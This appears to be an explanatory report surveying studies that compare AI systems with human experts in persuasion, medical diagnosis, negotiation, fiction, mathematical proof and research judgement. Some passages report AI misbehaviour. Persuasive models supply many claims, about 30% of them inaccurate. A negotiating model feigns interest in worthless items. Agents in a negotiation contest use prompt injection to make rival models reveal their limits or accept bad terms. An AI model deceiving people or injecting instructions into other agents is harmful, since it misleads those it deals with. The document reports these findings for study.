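Many people would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the second row is the better test of persuasion. Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people got used to its style. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professionals.

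In an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 5,000 Americans read political messages written by GPT-4 or by professional experts in persuasion. GPT-4's messages were about as effective as the experts' overall and more effective on some issues. The experiment compared single written messages, so it didn't test an expert's ability to respond to the listener.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg and another team then examined what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The team varied the models' size, instructions and training, and how much the models knew about the person.

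Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. In the most useful method, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds, then picked the most promising of a dozen or more candidates at each turn. Instructions increased the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point on the 100-point scale. This is surprising because a smaller 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the listener.

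Models were most persuasive when told to give the person lots of facts and evidence. Two techniques that campaigners use did worse than a plain request to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by asking about the listener's experiences. Across all the versions tested, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

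The effect therefore came largely from supplying more information, and accuracy fell. When GPT-4.5 was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 70% to 56%. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points and used more than 20 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of which were inaccurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims made the model more persuasive, since a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones.

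In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for political candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. They also found that the models relied on factual claims and evidence, some of it false, rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

Persuading people with facts isn't a new tactic, but no campaigner could produce 20 relevant claims about any of 707 issues in a conversation lasting a few minutes. The models could also have used an unfamiliar tactic, because the instructions covered only techniques that people had already named, and the number of claims left more than half of the variation in scores unexplained. For example, a subtle choice of which fact to mention first could have raised the scores without changing the number of claims.

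### Diagnosis

Microsoft published the largest recent comparison with doctors in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that organises a language model into a panel of imaginary doctors. MAI-DxO got 83% of the hardest cases right, 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors working alone got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

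*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

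In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates it after each finding.
- One picks the tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it.
- One looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- One checks for consistency and makes sure the tests exist.

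In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed it with a test, for a total of $795.

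The panel is an attempt to copy good medical practice, which doctors already know. Nori and colleagues cite a 1968 program that similarly worked through kidney cases step by step. How much the panel improves accuracy depends on the model and the cases. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000, from about $8,400. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

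Nori and colleagues attribute the models' lead to their combination of a general doctor's range and a specialist's depth. A hospital gets the same advantage in knowledge by calling in specialists, so it matters a great deal which doctors the models are compared with. The 2025 version tested 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, who would normally refer such patients to someone else. They were told to finish as many cases as they could and averaged under 12 minutes on each. The best scored 41%. The *Science* study still compared the system with individual doctors rather than specialist teams.

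A test built on published cases can show that a model does better than a doctor working alone. But it also can't test for diagnoses beyond the reach of medicine as a whole, even with better opponents, because the journal had a correct answer only where the patient's doctors had eventually reached one.

The simulation may also have helped or hurt the system in ways that are hard to measure. The gatekeeper had access to the true diagnosis, and it generated a plausible result when someone ordered a test that the real patient never had. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the answer, so the invented results probably had little effect.

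The absence of healthy patients is a bigger problem, because researchers can't measure how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people if everyone in the test cases is seriously ill. Suppose a system catches 83% of cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 but also wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it would find 83 of the 100 who have the disease and raise 1,998 false alarms.

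An earlier study in *Science*, from April 2026, compared OpenAI's o1-preview, by then an old model, with two experienced doctors on the real emergency records of 76 patients in Boston. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Reasoning Model Outperforms Doctors on Text-Based Diagnoses, Science Study Finds* reports that the model's diagnosis at triage, the first stage, was correct or very close for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lung was getting worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

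Reviewers couldn't tell which assessments the model had written and which the doctors had. This is modest evidence that the model didn't use an unfamiliar method, since reviewers would probably have noticed very strange reasoning. But a written explanation of a conclusion needn't show how the model reached it.

The model worked from text alone, while doctors normally also use what they see and hear. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model probably wouldn't have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Microsoft plans a study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving normal care. Researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'.

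### Negotiation and Diplomacy

The evidence on negotiation is older, but it includes some of the clearest examples of how reward shapes strategy. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained a small model to divide books, hats and balls with a partner, and rewarded it for the value of its share. The model learned to show interest in an item that was worth nothing to it so that it could later give the item up as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, which is familiar to market traders.

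Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for control of Europe, talk privately between turns and reveal their moves at the same time. No promise is binding, so players have to win allies and judge when an ally will betray them. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

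Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves, and then generated messages that fitted its plan. To keep it close to human play, its designers made it weigh the expected value of each move against a penalty for departing from what a person would probably do. An earlier program had learned a version of the game that had no conversation, training only by playing against itself. It did well among copies of itself but poorly among programs modelled on human players, who followed different conventions.

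Diplomacy players need others to cooperate, and nobody will cooperate with a proposal they don't understand, so an unfamiliar strategy may have to look familiar to work. This is an important difference from Go, where a better move is better whoever the opponent is.

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games in 2024 and found that Cicero won mainly through better tactics on the board. People were better than Cicero at deceiving and persuading other players. Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of what a leading model could do in the same game.

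In a 2025 competition at MIT, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that much of the advice for human negotiators also applied to the agents. Warm agents did better across the main measures, and dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share for themselves.

Agents in the competition also used prompt injection, an effective method with no real human equivalent, in which an agent hides instructions in its message to make the other model reveal its limits or accept bad terms. But people thought of this method and wrote it into the agents' instructions. It also exploits a weakness in the opposing model and would be useless against a person, so it is more like a loophole than an insight into bargaining.

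### Is human performance already near the ceiling?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few real-world tasks expose human limits so severe that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they said, much of the remaining error comes from chance, and skilled people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

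In terms of the Brier score, they claim that superforecasters have already made (p − q)² small, so nearly all of the remaining score is q(1 − q). The 2026 results fit this claim so far. Models quickly drew level with the professionals but did not clearly pass them, and neither models nor superforecasters reliably beat the market price. But models would also reach parity on their way to overtaking people. If the best systems started from the superforecasters' score of 0.081 and kept improving by 0.016 a year, they would reach 0.065 after a year, which would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level.

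The limit that chance sets on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 20 of 100 companies will miss a debt payment. Someone who knows only that rate gives each company a 20% risk and scores 0.16. Someone who has read all the accounts can pick out 20 companies with an 80% risk and 80 with a 5% risk, for an expected score of 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.0475, or 0.07. Neither forecaster is wrong about the odds, but the second has more information, and reading large amounts of material is one of a model's main strengths. This advantage may be small for elections, which thousands of people already study closely, and larger for obscure questions that no superforecaster has time to research.

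The persuasion results count somewhat more against the claim. In Schoenegger's experiment, participants who followed bad advice lost part of their bonus, and Claude persuaded participants to follow it about ten percentage points more often than paid human persuaders did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the stakes were small, that the human persuaders had no training and that the participants didn't know the advice was against their interests. Persuading someone to give a wrong quiz answer is also very different from persuading them to hand over their savings. The *Science* study measured opinions, which people can change without losing anything, and it had no human persuaders for comparison.

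Diagnosis, which was not one of their two examples, shows how much the room for improvement depends on the task. The patient already has the disease, so more questions and tests can remove most of the uncertainty, whereas nobody can run a test on next year's election. On the hard cases, individual general doctors were far below the ceiling, with 36% against 83%. A team of specialists might be close to it, and comparing the models with such a team would show whether they have passed the best that medicine can do or only what one doctor can remember.

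## What is known about writing, explanation and research judgement?

There is no test that can confirm the quality of a short story the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and it may take 20 years to learn whether someone chose a good research problem. Researchers who study these tasks mostly ask experts to compare pieces of work without telling them who or what produced each one, then measure how far the experts agree. Occasionally they wait to see how research choices turn out.

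Agreement limits what a panel can show. The usual measure, kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two stories and agree 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the judges share a standard and make independent mistakes, each picks the better story about 82% of the time, and a majority of three picks it 91% of the time. Judges who often disagree can therefore still detect a real difference in quality. But they rely on their shared taste to do so, and two judges can outvote a third who understands an unfamiliar form.

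### Fiction in other people's styles

The most informative blind test of literary writing is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, a 2025 paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers from graduate creative writing programmes produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight expert readers and 131 lay readers compared the passages in pairs.

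*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 paper on the same experiment, reports that experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from a prompt. After the team trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, experts preferred its passages 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI writing in both cases.

Much of the improvement came from removing bad writing habits. After the extra training, models used fewer clichés than the prompted models did, and the best AI detector flagged 3% of their passages, compared with 97% for the prompted models.

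On this task, the models imitated authors at least as well as trained writers did. But a passage did well by resembling the imitated author's existing books, so the experiment did not reward new forms. The human writers were also working in someone else's voice, and a 450-word passage is weak evidence of whether a model can sustain a novel.

Researchers who looked for variety in models' writing found little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The metaphors formed two main clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. The similarity between models from different companies is more striking than repetition by a single model, which can still surprise a reader who sees only one of its answers.

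Models of that period were also poor judges of writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a 2025 paper by Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, tested models on nearly 5,000 judgements of which of two texts was better. Leading models, including ones that excelled at reasoning, did barely better than guessing, so being good at mathematics evidently didn't make a model a good judge of writing. A model trained on professional writers' edits got 74% right, and when it chose between drafts, experts preferred its choice 66% of the time. Current models may do much better.

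### Correct proofs that are hard to read

Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because the same model can write both a proof and its explanation. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. In the June 2026 round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each system's solutions an animal name and sent them to two or three specialists.

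The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by "standard arguments", or by citing papers that didn't contain it. Several reused phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. But some ideas impressed the referees. One system, for example, solved a problem about random differential equations with an approach unlike the human solution.

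In the October round, around 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. The leading entry, ProofCouncil, is software that calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models many times. First Proof (2026) gives its results alongside those of Astra alone:

| System | Correct | Adequate citations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $36 |
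| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $1,888 |

Extra computing bought more correct proofs and better citations. Exposition stayed "generally weak", and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores.

Terence Tao had described the same fault in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) calls the models' record on exposition "decidedly mixed". Their grammar is nearly flawless, but they often dwell on trivialities and rush through the most interesting part, or even obscure it. They also tend not to explain how a result relates to earlier work or give the overview a reader needs to decide whether to continue.

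Tao expects this to improve, but he thinks an explanation can also be too polished. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows where to slow down. He came to understand the mathematician Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by working through papers that had left him very frustrated. A model trained with a grader that rewards smooth prose might learn to remove these signs of difficulty.

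Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and making the result part of the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. Automatic checks cover only verification, which also helps models find proofs. This plausibly explains why models have become so much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, since a badly explained proof can pass an automatic check as easily as a clear one.

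In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that explanation is the main point of mathematical work. He says that people who don't understand an answer can't work out what they need to know next, so the answer also loses much of its practical value. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it fully, and even if it is valid, it has had far less impact than a proof of that conjecture should.

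Cohn calls much of what models write "math slop", meaning work that may be correct and contain important new ideas but is cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary complications. He adds that human work often goes through a slop stage too, though authors try to get past it. Part of the difference may therefore be that mathematicians now see models' first drafts but seldom see their colleagues'.

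Opinions about what models are good for have changed quickly. As recently as December 2025, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

### Do better explanations follow soon enough?

The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released only as code. He said that a written version would be a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He initially gave its length as 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real length is 60,000. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent advocate of formal proof, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

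Experts found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis easier to absorb. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Lance Fortnow of the Computational Complexity blog was already directing readers who wanted to understand the proof to Ryan O'Donnell's paper instead of OpenAI's. He approved of O'Donnell's decision to aim for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. His comment is more about priorities than the quality of OpenAI's writing, but a person had to decide to put simplicity first.

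*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes the first paper about the construction in the AI's Navier–Stokes proof, by Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol. They used AI to decipher the argument and checked the resulting statements against the AI's formal proof. They expressly did not claim to have verified the construction themselves. The mathematician Scott Armstrong thinks people will still understand the proof, but some weeks after it appears instead of before.

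Events after the Riemann announcement give Armstrong's view some support. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists what had appeared within ten days:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.
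- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which states which steps it still takes on trust.

Models can evidently do much of the explaining when someone directs them. The people directing them still decided what a reader needed and what to leave out, and referees criticised those kinds of decisions in the First Proof solutions. The 73 pages are easier to read partly because some of the hardest steps may be missing, although Adriazola is open about which ones.

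Seeing whether readers can do something new with an argument is a better test of whether they understand it than counting its pages. Bernardo Subercaseaux soon noticed that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also gives a faster way to simulate "nondeterministic" machines, which can explore many possible computations at once. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the Riemann proof's method to related hypotheses for whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. This is a first sign that the method can be reused, which Gowers's cap-set test requires. But Axiom develops AI for mathematics, so its result may show that a machine could reuse the method before people understood it.

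Speed may not be enough if there is too much to explain. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October. In 1979 the two computer scientists had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They now argue that mass production exhausts the human attention this process depends on. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the reviewing would take about 30 person-years.

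AI can also reduce the attention people need to check research. When Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. By McBurnett's account, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis. No journal could have refereed it so fast. But finding false statements is a task that can be checked exactly, so this success doesn't show that models can choose what to explain.

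Some people put less weight on explanation. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, welcomes AI's ability to establish useful truths that people may not understand. But a proof that mathematicians can't follow would still have a practical drawback, because they couldn't learn an unfamiliar strategy from it.

### Predicting which experiments will work

Choosing between two experiments is easier to test than choosing a research career, because one of the experiments eventually does better. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, a 2024 study, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a real paper's abstract, one with altered results. The neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, and the models picked it 81.4% of the time.

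The team measured which version of the summary was more predictable to each model, without having the models write any reasoning. The models did much worse when they saw only the passages containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods. A model trained on far more papers than any scientist has read might in this way pick up faint regularities that an expert would find hard to describe. The models may therefore be using an unfamiliar method. But they predated reasoning models, so trial and error can't explain their performance, and the altered summaries may have been less predictable for reasons unrelated to science.

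*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tests research judgement more directly. A language model had to predict which of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get round safety training, would score better on a set of benchmarks. All the test pairs came from papers published after the model's training data ended.

OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did no better than guessing, even with a search tool for earlier papers. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs with known outcomes and gave it the same kind of tool. The trained model was right on 77% of the full test set. On a smaller set of language-processing pairs, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Those scores would fit 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45, and if the set was that small, a fair amount of the gap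 could be luck. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have judged using hints from a finished paper.

This matches the result for literary taste. In both cases, general reasoning ability helped little, but a few thousand examples of good and bad outcomes helped a great deal. This counts against the expectation that judgement will transfer from mathematics, but it is encouraging for fields where people can collect a record of what worked. It also suggests that experts set a low standard here. When specialists do no better than chance, even a modest ability to predict results is superhuman. The study doesn't identify what information the model used that the specialists missed.

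### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

Experts can misjudge an idea before anyone has carried it out. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had language processing researchers review project ideas without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI. On a 10-point scale, AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. However, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the AI produced were distinct.

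In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

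That is a deficit in judgement, at least for the models of 2024. It also shows a risk of rubric rewards, since a model trained on the reviewers' first scores would have learned to produce ideas that are rated lower later. The later scores were still opinions about a short paper, because the team couldn't wait to see whether anyone built on the work.

Good judgement also includes knowing when one's own attempt has failed. First Proof's October round deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered when in doubt. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers. Three of the five it submitted were correct. Astra alone was right on seven of ten, so withholding answers didn't make Siege's submissions more reliable than Astra's, though the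 sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Research at work

Developers also measure how well their models do real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved complex code for running finished models.

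Writing code for running models at scale is harder for agents than watching a training run, which is surprising because the code has the more obvious automatic test. Watching a training run takes some judgement about whether a strange curve matters, but most of the signs are familiar. The code has to work within a large existing system. So whether a task has an exact check is only one influence on how well agents do it, and how much they need to know about their surroundings may matter as much.

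None of these figures measures how well agents choose what to research, because people assigned the tasks. They probably also picked tasks they thought an agent could do. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that in OpenAI's earlier September report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

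Scientists in other fields report a similar division of labour. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing.

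The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and didn't test the quality of any hypothesis. Still, one would expect a growing backlog if AI helped scientists think of hypotheses faster than it helped them rule them out. A model with the "nose" for promising directions that Gowers describes should shorten the backlog, or at least help scientists decide which hypotheses to ignore.

### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

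Nobody has a good test for the most important kind of research judgement. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can do it. First Proof therefore tests only proofs.

*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) shows why this is difficult by inventing a concept, the "Goedecke set", defined as the set of all natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The definition is clear and probably new, but there is no reason to think it is useful. A good concept makes many other facts easier to see. A model could produce a thousand definitions like this one in an afternoon, and a reader would have no quick way to find a useful one among them.

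Later success is an imperfect measure of whether a research problem was worth choosing, even for those willing to wait for it, because a problem that attracts many talented people will produce more results than one that attracts none. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he says her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to. That is strong evidence that the problem was worth choosing. But if a leading AI company announced that its model had predicted a question would be fruitful, enough people might work on it to make the prediction come true.
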